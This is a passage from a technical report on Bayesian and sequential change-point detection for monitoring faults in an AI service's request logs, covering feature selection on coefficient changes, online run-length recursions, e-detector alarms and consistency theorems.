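P(|βₖ₊₁,ⱼ − βₖⱼ| > *c* given the data) ≈ (number of draws in which |βₖ₊₁,ⱼ − βₖⱼ| > *c*) / (number of draws)

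Here *c* is the smallest change the operator cares about. Both coefficients must come from the same draw, because they depend on the same change point.

Here the effect of length is the gap between the two error rates, and *c* is 5 percentage points. With flat priors and a normal approximation, the probability of a change that large is about 6% at the first release and about 99% for the fault in the worked example, where the error rate on long prompts rises from 5% to 15%. At the second release it is 56%, even though the estimated effect is unchanged, because the last segment is so short that the standard error of the effect is about 8 points. A large change in either direction is still plausible, so an operator should read this probability alongside an interval for the difference.

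The prior also rules out finding that a feature such as prompt length matters and that its effect has stayed exactly the same. In the model of Datta and colleagues, a feature included in two segments gets two separate coefficients from a continuous prior, so the probability that they are exactly equal is zero. A comparison that allows for equality can support that finding. For example, comparing a shared error rate for the latest 20 long prompts and the previous 400 with a new rate for the latest 20 gives a Bayes factor of about 5 in favour of the shared rate.

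### Selecting the coefficients that change

Dufays, Houndetoungan and Coën (2020), in *Selective linear segmentation for detecting relevant parameter changes*, build a method around this comparison. They rewrite the regression so that its unknowns are the first segment's coefficients and the later changes to them. In the notation used here,

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ′β₁ + Σₖ *x*ᵢ′Δₖ × 1(*i* > τₖ) + εᵢ, where Δₖ = βₖ₊₁ − βₖ

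The factor 1(*i* > τₖ) is 1 after change point *k* and 0 before it. If a release affects only long prompts, every entry of Δₖ is zero except the one for length. Finding which effects changed is then an ordinary feature-selection problem, but with 20 coefficients and two change points it has 2⁴⁰ possible answers, or about a trillion.

When there are ten or fewer possible changes, Dufays and colleagues suggest scoring every combination. Otherwise they use a penalty to propose promising ones. For a difference of size |Δ| the penalty is

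(λ / log 2) × log[(2|Δ|/*a* + ζ) / (|Δ|/*a* + ζ)]

with ζ set to about 0.014. The penalty is zero when Δ is zero, reaches 99% of λ when |Δ| equals *a*, and is almost flat beyond that. A large change therefore costs barely more than a moderate one. The better-known lasso penalty, λ|Δ|, keeps growing with the size of the change, so it pulls large changes towards zero as well. To fit the model, Dufays and colleagues approximate their penalty with a mixture of two normal curves, which amounts to a spike-and-slab prior on the differences.

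They try 100 settings of the penalty. Each setting yields a set of changed coefficients, and the marginal likelihood of each set determines its posterior probability. In large samples, the score subtracts ½(*m* + *b*) log *n* from a measure of fit, where *m* is the number of changed coefficients and *b* is the number of change points at which something changed. In a log of 4,000 requests, this subtracts 8.3 on the log scale for a change point that alters one coefficient and 87 for one that alters all 20. Much stronger evidence is therefore needed to justify a change point in a model that renews every coefficient at each one.

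In one simulation, 100 features drive the outcome and ten of the coefficients change sign halfway through 1,024 observations. The method found ten changed coefficients in all 100 runs. This was an easy test, since each change was roughly thirty times its standard error. A harder simulation used 256 observations and 13 coefficients, and the number that changed ranged from none to all. The method identified the right number of segments for a coefficient at least 89% of the time on average, whereas the lasso tended to report changes in coefficients that stayed constant.

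The main weakness is that Dufays and colleagues find candidate dates with a separate scan before selecting which coefficients changed at those dates. They prove that spurious candidates do no harm in large samples, because all the differences at such a date shrink to zero, which removes the date. However, the selection step cannot recover a date that the scan missed. In a simulated series whose behaviour barely changed, the candidates included a date near every true change in only 25.5% of runs, and the correct model received a probability of 10% or more in only 23.2%. The scan also penalises every segment for a full set of new coefficients, which makes a fault on one kind of request harder to detect.

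### Sparse differences inside the full model

The joint model avoids this problem if the spike-and-slab prior goes on the differences Δₖ instead of on each segment's coefficients. Each feature then has an indicator at each change point, and the posterior probability that the indicator equals 1 is the probability that the feature's effect changed there. The model still estimates the dates and the changed effects together.

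*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) uses such indicators for the sizes of breaks. Its spike is exactly zero, and its slab is a non-local prior, which concentrates its probability away from zero. With an ordinary slab, a tiny difference could plausibly have come from either the spike or the slab, so the indicator would stay uncertain.

*Sparse change detection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2022) argues that sparse differences are a more natural assumption than sparse coefficients, since the analyst is interested in the change. It gives the example of genetics, where many features have an effect and assuming sparse coefficients would be wrong. Request logs may be similar. Error rates could depend slightly on length, language, client and many other features, while a server fault alters only one of these effects. *Detection and inference of changes in high-dimensional linear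 regression with non-sparse structures* (2024) detects change points without assuming that either the coefficients or their differences are sparse. It needs sparse differences only to identify which coefficients changed.

The shape of the prior affects how far an operator can trust the probabilities. The fused lasso penalises the absolute differences between neighbouring values, and its Bayesian version puts a Laplace prior on those differences. *Horseshoe shrinkage methods for Bayesian fusion estimation* (2021) notes that the single most probable estimate under this prior converges to the truth at a nearly optimal rate, but the posterior as a whole does not. A monitor needs the whole posterior to report probabilities. In place of the Laplace prior, the paper uses a horseshoe prior, which the review *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021) describes as more flexible. Both works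 discuss a series of means without features, so the approach would still need testing in a regression.

The changes a method can find also depend on which differences its penalty covers. *A Generalized Adaptive Joint Learning Framework for High-Dimensional Time-Varying Models* (Chen and Ran, 2026) combines feature selection with a fused penalty, but applies the penalty only to the baseline curve. The method keeps or drops each feature for the whole period. On a request log, it could find a jump in the baseline error rate, but it would not search for a change point in the effect of length.

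Using a sparse prior on differences also has drawbacks. A coefficient in the third segment is now β₁ + Δ₁ + Δ₂, so the segments no longer separate into independent regressions once the dates are fixed. Under this prior, most effects are also likely to survive a change, which is reasonable for a server fault but doubtful when a provider replaces the whole model. And if a feature stops mattering, its difference has to cancel its old coefficient exactly, which has zero probability under a continuous slab. We can therefore use this prior to infer that an effect stayed the same, but not that it vanished. The reverse is true of a prior with an exact spike on each segment's coefficients.

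### Features that became more or less common

The methods so far model the outcome given the features, and none of them estimates whether the mix of requests has changed. The generalized Bayesian method of Wang and colleagues does, by training a classifier to guess which segment a row came from. For row *i* and segment *k*,

P(row *i* belongs to segment *k*) = exp(*x*ᵢ′*b*ₖ) / Σₗ exp(*x*ᵢ′*b*ₗ)

The coefficients *b*ₖ describe what is typical of a segment, unlike the βₖ, which predict the outcome. For any proposed change points, the multinomial logistic loss is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to each row's correct segment, summed over all rows. The posterior is proportional to exp(−loss) times the prior. The method is called generalized Bayesian because a loss replaces the likelihood, so the analyst needs no model of how the rows arose.

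A change point is good if the classifier can separate the data before it from the data after it, and the difference *b*ₖ₊₁ − *b*ₖ indicates which features the classifier uses to separate them. When there are many features, Wang and colleagues put a horseshoe prior on these coefficients.

In the earlier example, a new customer's long documents raise the share of long prompts from 10% to 40%. Long prompts become four times as common as before, and short ones two-thirds as common. The ratio of those two numbers is 6, so the coefficient on length differs by about log 6, or 1.8, between the segments, and the classifier detects this change easily.

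Suppose a server fault triples the error rate on long prompts while the mix of requests stays the same. A row's features then don't indicate whether it came from before or after the change, so the differences are all zero and the method detects nothing. Given features alone, it can detect an input shift but not a behaviour change, because the calculation doesn't use the outcome *y*.

Adding the outcome to each row changes this. The log odds that a row came from after the change, apart from a constant, split into two parts:

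log [p(*x*, *y* | after) / p(*x*, *y* | before)] = log [p(*x* | after) / p(*x* | before)] + log [p(*y* | *x*, after) / p(*y* | *x*, before)]

The first part on the right is the input shift and the second is the behaviour change. If *y* is a yes-or-no outcome that follows a logistic regression, the second part equals

*y* × *x*′(β_after − β_before) + a term that depends only on *x*

The classifier therefore needs extra columns containing the outcome multiplied by each feature. Leaving aside shrinkage from the prior, the coefficient on one of these products is the change in that feature's effect. If the error rate on long prompts rises from 5% to 15%, this coefficient is 1.21, the same value as in the outcome regression. If the operator adds only the outcome, the classifier can use little more than the small rise in the overall error rate.

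In this example, the leftover term also adds log(0.85/0.95), or −0.11, to the coefficient on length, although long prompts are as common as before. So once outcomes are in the data, the coefficients on the plain features no longer measure input shift alone. An operator could run the method twice, first with features only and then with the outcomes and products added. A change point that appears only in the second run suggests a behaviour change.

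Wang and colleagues use product columns in their simulations to detect changes in how variables are correlated. Each simulated series has 600 rows and two change points. They score the estimated segments with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. When the number of changes was known, their method scored 0.97 to 0.98 on changes in correlation and 0.998 on changes in the mean. When the method also had to estimate the number of changes, its score fell to about 0.8 for correlations but only to 0.98 for means. Changes in the relation between columns, which include behaviour changes, are evidently harder to count than changes in an average.

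The choice of columns limits what the classifier can find. *A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints* simulates a network of 50 nodes in which 20 nodes swap communities and later swap back. The total numbers of links and triangles show no visible break at either date, so a method that receives only those totals has no signal from which to detect the swaps. The paper also warns against giving the classifier intercepts, which can distort the posterior for the dates. One likely reason is that, with an intercept, a classifier could do well on a very uneven split by always choosing the longer segment.

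*Bayes Watch* (Murph, Storlie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, looks for the responsible variables only after it has found a change. It monitored the inputs of a model that identifies Mayo Clinic patients who may need palliative care, because enough outcomes can take weeks or months to arrive. After finding a change, it measures the distance between the fitted distributions before and after the change, then ranks each variable by how much of that distance it accounts for. In data from 2020, it found a change in early June, when a fault in the data pipeline had caused several variables to drop to zero. The clinic's team had noticed the fault only several days after the change. This was an input shift, but it needed fixing as urgently as a fault in the model would have.

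### How much a recorded feature helps

A recorded feature can greatly reduce the amount of data needed to detect a fault.

Suppose a fault moves the average outcome by *d* on a share *s* of requests, with *d* measured in standard deviations of a single outcome. There are *N* independent requests before the change and *N* after it. If nothing in the log marks the affected requests, the operator can compare only the overall averages. They differ by *sd*, and the standard error of the difference is √(2/*N*). For the difference to be *z* standard errors from zero, the log needs

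*N* = 2*z*² / (*s*²*d*²)

If a feature marks the affected requests, the operator can leave out all the others. The averages now differ by the full *d*. Only *sN* requests remain on each side, so the standard error is √(2/(*sN*)) and

*N* = 2*z*² / (*sd*²)

The marked comparison needs fewer requests by a factor of 1/*s*. In an intermediate case, a feature may pick out a larger group that contains every affected request. If that group is a share *f* of all requests, its average moves by *sd*/*f*, and *N* = 2*z*²*f* / (*s*²*d*²).

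For a fault that affects 0.8% of requests and moves their average by half a standard deviation, a threshold of four standard errors gives these figures:

| What the log records | Requests needed on each side | Days at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that marks the affected requests | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| A feature shared by 10% of requests, including all the affected ones | 200,000 | 20 |
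| A feature that marks exactly the affected requests | 16,000 | 1.6 |

The feature cuts the requirement by a factor of 125. Having to search for the right feature raises it again, but by much less. With 800 candidate groups, the log Bayes factor has to be higher by about log 800, or 6.7, which nearly doubles the 16,000. For a fault that affects half of all requests, the feature cuts the requirement only by a factor of two, and the search could cancel nearly all of that. The reduction is also smaller for yes-or-no outcomes, because their variance grows as a low error rate rises. If errors on the affected 0.8% of requests go from 5% to 15%, the factor is about 68.

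Companies that run online experiments use the same arithmetic. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) explains that if only 5% of users ever encounter a new product feature, measuring the effect on those users and scaling it down reduces the variance of the overall estimate about twentyfold. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) notes that affected users also tend to resemble each other more than users in general do, which reduces the variance further.

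Sometimes the mark exists on only one side of the comparison, as when a log starts recording which server handled each request only after an update. Deng and colleagues solve a similar problem in experiments where use of a new feature can be observed only in the treated group. They use other variables to predict who in the control group would have used it, and in one real experiment they cut the variance by a factor of 60. Random assignment made their two groups comparable, but requests from before and after an update may not be.

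If no recorded feature marks the affected requests, the change-point model can represent the fault only as a shift in its intercept. In the example, that shift is 0.004 standard deviations. With 30 days of data on each side, it would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the model would most likely detect no change. That would be very weak evidence that the system had no fault. If a recorded feature is correlated with the missing one, the model may attribute the fault to that feature instead.

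Adding one column to the log may help with this problem as much as collecting 125 times the traffic, but the column has to match the cause. If a faulty server receives requests at random, no property of the requests will distinguish the affected ones, so the log has to record which server handled each request.

An outcome with less background noise also helps. Suppose the fault makes the system insert characters from the wrong script into 10% of the affected answers, and this otherwise happens in one answer in 10,000. About 25,000 requests on each side would then be enough, even if nothing marks the affected requests.

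An operator who still has the old version can also send the same requests to both versions and see where the outputs differ. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes that finding every such request takes a lot of resources, and studies the effect of checking only a sample. The resulting bias is inversely proportional to the sample size.

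## From looking back to a live alarm

The model described so far analyses a finished log. The Gibbs sampler of Datta and colleagues needs every request before it starts its 100,000 passes. It has to start again when another request arrives, because new data can alter the probability of every past date and feature. An operator could refit the model every night, but a fault that began in the morning would then run all day. Each refit could also raise a false alarm. If thirty nightly fits were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the month would be 79%. Successive fits share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

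A monitor needs a way to update its probabilities with little computation after each request, and a rule for when to alert someone. Xie writes such a rule as an alarm time, the first time a statistic computed from the scores so far exceeds a threshold.

### The run-length recursion

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, supply the cheap update. Their method tracks the run length *r*, the number of requests since the last change point. After each request, the current segment either continues, so *r* grows by one, or ends, so *r* resets to zero:

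growth: P(*r* + 1, data to *t*) = P(*r*, data to *t* − 1) × π(*r*) × (1 − *H*)

reset: P(0, data to *t*) = Σᵣ P(*r*, data to *t* − 1) × π(*r*) × *H*

Here π(*r*) is the probability of the newest outcome, predicted from the *r* outcomes before it. The hazard rate *H* is the prior probability that a segment ends at any given request. If the hazard rate is constant and segments last λ requests on average, *H* is 1/λ. Dividing each result by the total over all run lengths gives the posterior over run lengths.

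Suppose 4 of the 98 long prompts in the current segment produced errors. With a flat prior on the error rate, the predicted probability of an error after a run with *e* errors in *r* requests is (*e* + 1)/(*r* + 2), which is 5% here. Let *H* be 1/100, which is far too high for a real service but keeps the numbers readable. Now suppose the next three long prompts all produce errors.

1. The old run predicted the first error with probability 0.05. Growth gives 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 and reset gives 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Dividing by their sum gives 99% and 1%.
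2. The old run now has 5 errors in 99 requests and predicts another with probability 6/101, or 0.059. A new run has no data and predicts one with probability 1/2. Growth gives 0.99 × 0.059 × 0.99 = 0.0582 for the old run and 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.0050 for the new one. Reset gives 0.0006.
3. The old run predicts a third error with probability 7/102, or 0.069. A run consisting of one error predicts it with probability 2/3, and an empty run with probability 1/2. The products are 0.0620, 0.0512 and 0.0050, and reset gives 0.0012.

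| Run length | After one error | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old run continues | 99% | 91.2% | 51.9% |
| 2 | | | 42.9% |
| 1 | | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

After three errors, the probability that the old segment has ended is 48%. A fourth error would raise it to 90%. If the third request had succeeded instead, the probability would have fallen to about 4%.

The bottom row, the probability of run length zero, always equals the constant hazard rate *H*. This is because a reset in this version takes effect from the next request, so the newest outcome is no evidence for or against it. An alarm set on this row would never go off, so the operator should instead watch the probability that the old run has ended.

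Like the retrospective model, the recursion treats outcomes within a segment as independent and starts afresh after each change. Every request adds a possible run length, so the computation per update keeps growing. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the tail of the run-length distribution once its total probability is below about 0.0001, which reduces the average computation per update to the order of a typical run length. A service that changes once a month and handles 10,000 requests a day would still have to update about 300,000 run lengths per request. Grouping requests into five-minute batches reduces this to 8,640 run lengths per batch.

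### Adding feature selection

The example used a single error rate. To select features as well, the monitor can treat each subset of features as a separate model of the outcome. With *p* features there are 2ᵖ subsets, and each needs its own prediction for each run length. Twenty features give 1,048,576 subsets, so 1,000 run lengths would mean updating about a billion combinations.

Knoblauch and Damoulas (2018), in *Spatio-temporal Bayesian On-line Changepoint Detection with Model Selection*, give the recursion for run length and model together. They designed it for measurements spread over a map, with models that differ in how far back and how far away they look, but it works for any list of models fixed in advance. For a model *m*,

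growth: P(*r* + 1, *m*, data to *t*) = P(*r*, *m*, data to *t* − 1) × πₘ(*r*) × (1 − *H*)

reset: P(0, *m*, data to *t*) = *q*(*m*) × πₘ(new) × *H* × Σ P(*r*, *m*′, data to *t* − 1)

The sum runs over all run lengths and all models *m*′. The model stays the same within a segment. At a change point, the monitor draws a new model from the prior *q*(*m*), regardless of the old one. Here the newest request already belongs to the new segment, so πₘ(new) is the prediction from the model's prior alone.

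Knoblauch and Damoulas's printed growth formula has an extra factor, the model's current probability given the run length. The factor doesn't follow from their prior, since P(*r*, *m*, data to *t* − 1) already includes that probability. An implementation should leave it out. With two equally probable models, including it would halve the weight of every continuing segment at that step.

Summing over run lengths gives the posterior probability of each subset. Adding the probabilities of all subsets that contain prompt length gives prompt length's inclusion probability in the current segment. This probability is updated after every request.

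The predictions πₘ(*r*) are easy to compute for linear regression with normal priors, or for separate error rates in a few groups. Logistic regression needs an approximation. *An Online Algorithm for Bayesian Variable Selection in Logistic Regression Models* (2025) updates the selection without keeping individual past records, with results close to those of a full refit. Its method doesn't model change points, so it could supply only the update within a segment.

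### Pruning and beam search

An operator can shorten the list of models by limiting how many features may matter at once. Allowing at most two of twenty features leaves 211 subsets instead of about a million. This limit is reasonable for a server fault, but less so if many features have small effects on the error rate.

The other remedy is to drop improbable combinations as the log grows. Knoblauch and Damoulas prune the run lengths of each model separately. Pruning can discard a date that has little support now but later turns out to be the right one. Yang and colleagues tested this in simulated series with a change in the mean and unknown noise. When they kept only the 50 most probable dates, they still found the right single best date in most cases, but the sets of dates that should have held 95% of the probability were off by an average of 57 percentage points. Their alternative merges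 neighbouring dates that imply similar behaviour after the change, so none is dropped. With the same limit of 50, the average error was 0.3 points.

Li and colleagues work with whole histories of changes. Each batch of data either follows a change or doesn't, so the number of possible histories doubles with every batch. A greedy search keeps only the more probable branch each time and therefore misses changes whose evidence builds up slowly. In the example above, it would have discarded the new run after the second error, when its probability was 8%, and could not have raised that probability to 43% after the third.

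Beam search keeps the *K* best histories. When a batch arrives, each history splits in two, and the search ranks all 2*K* and keeps the best *K*, so later data can overturn an earlier decision. Li and colleagues found that the surviving histories tended to share most of their earlier decisions. They therefore discard the bottom third, then keep at least one member of every remaining pair of branches. A beam could hold combinations of dates and feature subsets in the same way, but it might drop a pair of features that matter only together before their joint effect became visible.

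After a change, their method also keeps part of what it had learned, widening the uncertainty about all parameters by the same factor instead of returning to the original prior. That suits an update that leaves most behaviour unchanged, but the method doesn't identify which coefficient changed. *Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors* (2026) has a similar limit. It raises an alarm at a reset probability of 50%, but the alarm applies to the coefficients as a group.

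### Alarms from a posterior probability

The simplest Bayesian rule raises an alarm when the probability of a change reaches some level *c*. If the prior and the likelihood are right, at least 90% of the alarms raised at *c* = 0.9 follow a real change. An operator can weigh that figure against the disruption of waking an engineer.

The prior matters a great deal, however. Yang and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to waiting until the Bayes factor for a change reaches

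*c* × P(no change) / [(1 − *c*) × P(change)]

With *c* = 0.9, the Bayes factor must reach 81 if the prior probability is 10%, and 891 if it is 1%. Few operators know to within a factor of ten how often their provider changes the system.

A bad prior can turn three errors in a row into a false alarm. A healthy system with a 5% error rate produces such a streak once every 8,420 long prompts on average, or about every 17 days at 500 long prompts a day. With the hazard rate of 1/100, each streak would raise the probability of a change to around one half, and someone who took that figure literally would repeatedly investigate a healthy system.

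Yang and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold from data without a change. On the Azure traffic, they treated the first day as unchanged and used it to simulate six-day series. They then chose the threshold at which 10% of those series raised a false alarm. The prior probability of a change no longer affects the rule, because a different prior leads to a different threshold that offsets it. The false-alarm rate depends on how closely the simulated series resemble real traffic from an unchanged system.

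### Alarms from a sequential test

The first step in designing a sequential test is to set its false-alarm rate. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the number of observations between a change and its alarm. A higher threshold increases both. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two stricter alternatives to controlling the average run length, which limit the probability of any false alarm up to a chosen date or over the whole stream. For a service that runs indefinitely, the whole-stream limit slows detection, because the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

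Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a general way to guarantee an average run length. An e-detector is a non-negative quantity *M*ₜ, computed from the data up to time *t*, such that

E[*M*_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ and every distribution that the data might have without a change. A stopping rule is any way of deciding when to stop from the data seen so far. The alarm goes off at the first time *N* when *M* reaches 1/*a*. If *N* is always finite, then

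E[*N*] ≥ E[*M*_N] ≥ 1/*a*

The first inequality follows from the definition, and the second holds because *M* is at least 1/*a* when the alarm sounds. If the alarm has some chance of never sounding, the average run length is infinite, so the bound still holds.

The intuition comes from a gambler who, at each request, bets one new coin that the system has just changed. If the system hasn't changed, the bets are fair or worse, so on average the gambler can't hold more coins than he has put in. If he stops on reaching 300,000 coins, he must on average have put in at least 300,000, one per request.

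To build an e-detector, choose a factor *L*ₜ whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 while nothing has changed. Then start from *M*₀ = 0 and compute

*M*ₜ = *L*ₜ × (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1)

Suppose long prompts have an error rate of at most 5% before a change, and the operator wants to catch a rise to 15%. The factor is 0.15/0.05 = 3 after an error and 0.85/0.95 = 0.895 after a success. Its expected value is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1 at a 5% error rate, and less than 1 at lower rates. Short prompts get a factor of 1. If three consecutive requests are long prompts and all produce errors, *M* rises from 0 to 3, then 12, then 39. With 10,000 requests a day, a threshold of 300,000 gives an average of at least 30 days between false alarms.

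The 15% is only a guess. If the true rate after the change is 10% or 40%, the alarm may come later than it would have with the correct rate. The bound on false alarms still holds, because its proof uses only data from before any change.

A detector can have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. A rule that raises an alarm on the first request half the time, and otherwise waits for 600,000 requests, also has an average run length of 300,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors can't behave this way, because their probability of a false alarm by time *t* is at most *a* × *t*. With the threshold above, the probability of a false alarm on the first day is at most 3.3%.

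### How long the alarm takes

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the shortest possible detection delay as roughly log(1/*a*)/*D*, even when the distributions before and after the change are known. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which each observation after the change raises the log-likelihood ratio in favour of a change. When the error rate rises from 5% to 15%, *D* is 0.070 per long prompt.

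In the earlier worked example, 20% of requests have long prompts and only those are affected. *D* is 0.014 per request for a detector that watches long prompts and 0.0038 for one that watches the overall error rate, which rises from 5% to 7%. An operator who doesn't know which group a fault will affect can run one e-detector for each of the 800 groups and average them, since an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The affected group's e-detector then has to reach a value 800 times larger to set off the alarm, which adds log 800 to the numerator. For an average run length of 300,000 requests, the approximate delays are as follows.

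| What the detector watches | Delay in requests |
|---|---|
| The overall error rate | 3,350 |
| Long prompts, chosen in advance | 900 |
| 800 groups, one of which is long prompts | 1,370 |

Searching all the groups takes about 470 requests, or roughly an hour of traffic, but is still more than twice as fast as watching the overall rate.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the operator correctly describes the data before a change. In Shin and colleagues' method, those data need not be independent or identically distributed, but their true distribution must belong to the class for which *M* is an e-detector. In the example, the probability of an error on a long prompt must not exceed 5% whatever happened on earlier requests, so a long-run average of 5% is not enough. If an error raises the chance of another on the next turn of the conversation to 30%, the expected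 factor on that turn is about 1.5, and the bound on false alarms is no longer guaranteed.

A broader class of normal behaviour makes the guarantee safer but hides some changes. If any error rate up to 5% counts as normal, a rise from 1% to 4% does not count as a change. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) makes this precise for independent observations. Its condition requires a countable list of tests, each on a finite number of observations, such that for every changed distribution at least one test rejects more often than it does under any normal distribution.

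Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, drop the fixed limit and test only whether the distribution has changed, whatever it was originally. Their detector runs the bets against every candidate for the original distribution and uses the lowest total. It could detect a rise from 1% to 4%, but only if the system had run long enough beforehand to establish the 1% rate. Their main results assume independent observations, although they also construct a detector for a simple form of dependence.

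Zhou and colleagues estimate normal behaviour from a calibration set of requests collected before monitoring starts. Their bound on the average run length requires independent data and holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. In their experiments, sets of 30 were enough.

### Combining the two

When an e-detector crosses its threshold, the operator knows that such a crossing would be rare in an unchanged system, but not how probable it is that the system changed, when it changed, or which features were involved. The Bayesian posterior provides all three, along with their uncertainty, though its probabilities are only as good as its prior and likelihood. The false-alarm guarantee seems the better basis for the alarm in a monitor that has to run unattended for months, while the posterior is more useful to the engineer who then has to find the fault.

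Yang and colleagues note that their Bayes factor, with a uniform prior on the date of the change, resembles the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, the classical form of the recursion for *M*ₜ. Both combine the evidence over possible dates, but the Bayes factor averages it and *M*ₜ adds it up.

The test itself can therefore use a Bayesian prior. Shin and colleagues show that if the distribution before the change is known, averaging the likelihood ratio over possible distributions after the change gives a valid e-detector. That average could use a spike-and-slab prior over which features changed and by how much. A poor prior would delay the alarm without causing extra false ones. If the likelihoods are for the outcome given the features, and the regression before the change is correct, a change in the mix of requests would not cause false alarms either.

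In practice, the operator has to estimate that regression. An ordinary Bayes factor averages over a prior for the regression's coefficients, so its false-alarm control holds on average over that prior and may fail for the actual system. Shin and colleagues mention a stricter ratio, which divides by the highest likelihood of any unchanged model. This restores the guarantee but makes the alarm slower.

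The simpler combination uses an e-detector to raise the alarm, then fits the retrospective model to the log up to that point. Stopping at an alarm does not bias the posterior if the prior and likelihood are right, but the model must allow for no change. If real changes come every 100 days and false alarms every 30 days, only about 23% of alarms are real. A model that assumed exactly one change point would produce a date for every false alarm, and would probably select a feature too.

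Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove a related limit for confidence sets. If a detector has a finite average run length, no method can guarantee that a set of dates before the alarm will contain the true change date 95% of the time, because the alarm may have come before any change. Their method can guarantee 95% coverage among alarms that follow a real change. It tests each date before the alarm as a possible change point and keeps those the test doesn't reject. It works with any detector, so an operator could use it to check the dates from the Bayesian fit. The basic version assumes independent observations and a known distribution before the change.

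Zhou and colleagues' monitor already combines detection with localisation, because it bets on its current estimate of the change date and the shifted features. It fixes each bet before the next observation arrives, so it can revise the estimate any number of times without losing the asymptotic false-alarm guarantee. A natural next step would be to replace that single estimate with a posterior over dates and features.

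An early alarm also leaves little data for the diagnosis. After 900 requests, the log would contain about 180 long prompts from the new segment, with 27 errors where 9 would be normal. That is strong evidence of a fault, but it may not be enough to tell whether the errors depend on prompt length or on features correlated with it. The operator can act on the alarm immediately and refit the model as more requests arrive.

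## Proofs, simulations and uses outside AI

An engineer who refits the model after an alarm needs to know how far to trust the change dates it estimates and the features it selects. The evidence so far comes from theorems about very long logs, simulations where the true changes and relevant features are known, and analyses of economic, medical and crime data.

### What the theorems establish

Nilabja Guha and Jyotishka Datta (a different Datta from the author of the house-price study) give the main proofs in *On Posterior consistency of Bayesian Changepoint models*. Let *M*₀ be the true model, with the right number of change points, the right positions and the right features. Let *M* be a rival with the wrong number of change points. Guha and Datta prove that

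BF(*M*, *M*₀) → 0 in probability as *n* → ∞

where BF(*M*, *M*₀) is the Bayes factor for the rival against the truth. In words, as the log grows, the data become far less probable under the rival than under the true model.

The same limit holds for a rival that has the right number of change points but puts at least one of them too far from its true position. With positions measured as fractions of the log, "too far" means

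max |*t*ₖ − *t*ₖ⁰| > εₙ

where *t*ₖ⁰ is the true position of change point *k*. The tolerance εₙ can shrink almost as fast as 1/*n*, up to powers of log *n*.

A fraction 1/*n* of a log with *n* requests is one request, so the error in the estimated date of a change stays at roughly the same number of requests however long the log becomes. More data improve the estimated coefficients on either side of the change but add no requests next to it. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* reaches a similar limit for its own model. If the size of a break is fixed, the method can settle on the right window of dates but not the exact date, however much data it has.

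Non-Bayesian methods can do about as well. Daren Wang and colleagues (2019) prove a location error rate of 1/*n*, up to a logarithmic factor, for a method that reduces the regression to a single series and looks for changes in its mean. The best earlier rate for several change points in a regression with many features was 1/√*n*, which is 100 requests in a 10,000-request log.

The logarithmic factors matter at realistic sample sizes. Guha and Datta require *n*εₙ to grow faster than (*q* log *n*)², where *q* is the largest number of features a model may include. For 10,000 requests, that expression is about 340 if *q* is 2. If *q* grows like log *n*, as in their example, it is about 7,200, which is most of the 10,000 requests. These are growth rates with unknown constants, so the actual error may be much smaller, but an operator can't use the theorem to predict how precisely one day's log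 will date a change.

The proof also implies that evidence against a spurious change point builds up slowly. Splitting a true segment in two adds *q* coefficients, which lowers the log Bayes factor by roughly (*q*/2) log *n*. With 10,000 logged requests, the odds against an unnecessary change point are therefore about 100 to 1 for a model with one feature and a million to 1 for a model with three. Missing a real change lowers the log Bayes factor by an amount proportional to *n*, so with enough data the model is much less likely to miss a real change than to add a spurious one.

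These results compare the truth with one set of dates at a time. A log has thousands of possible dates, and thousands of small Bayes factors can add up to a large total. A further theorem sums the posterior odds of all the wrong sets of features, even for the least favourable dates, but doesn't also sum over dates. The theorems as stated therefore don't prove that the posterior probability of the right answer approaches 1, although the rates in the proof suggest that the sum over both features and dates would also vanish.

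### The assumptions on a request log

Guha and Datta list six assumptions, A1 to A6.

- A1: The features are bounded. Yes-or-no features always are, and a system's maximum prompt length puts a bound on prompt length. Features with no upper limit are also acceptable if extreme values are rare enough.
- A2: The sizes of the true coefficients lie between fixed bounds, and the lower bound is above zero. This excludes effects that are very weak for the length of the log, such as a fault that moves an error rate from 2% to 2.1% in a day's requests.
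- A3: The number of features in a model grows more slowly than the fourth root of *n*. That root is 10 for 10,000 requests and about 32 for a million. The assumption restricts growth, so it doesn't rule out 20 features in any particular log, but it does suggest that models with many features need very long logs.
- A4: The prior variance of an included coefficient stays bounded as the log grows. The wide prior of Datta and colleagues breaks this rule, because its variance increases with the logarithm of the segment length. Guha and Datta note that their main formula also holds for large prior variances, so this is probably a minor gap.
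- A5: The change points sit at fixed fractions of the log, so every segment grows as the log does. This suits a study of last year's records better than a live alarm, which ought to go off while the new segment is still a tiny part of the log.
- A6: In every long stretch of the log, the features vary enough and don't duplicate each other. Formally, the eigenvalues of *X*′*X* must grow in proportion to the number of requests in the stretch.

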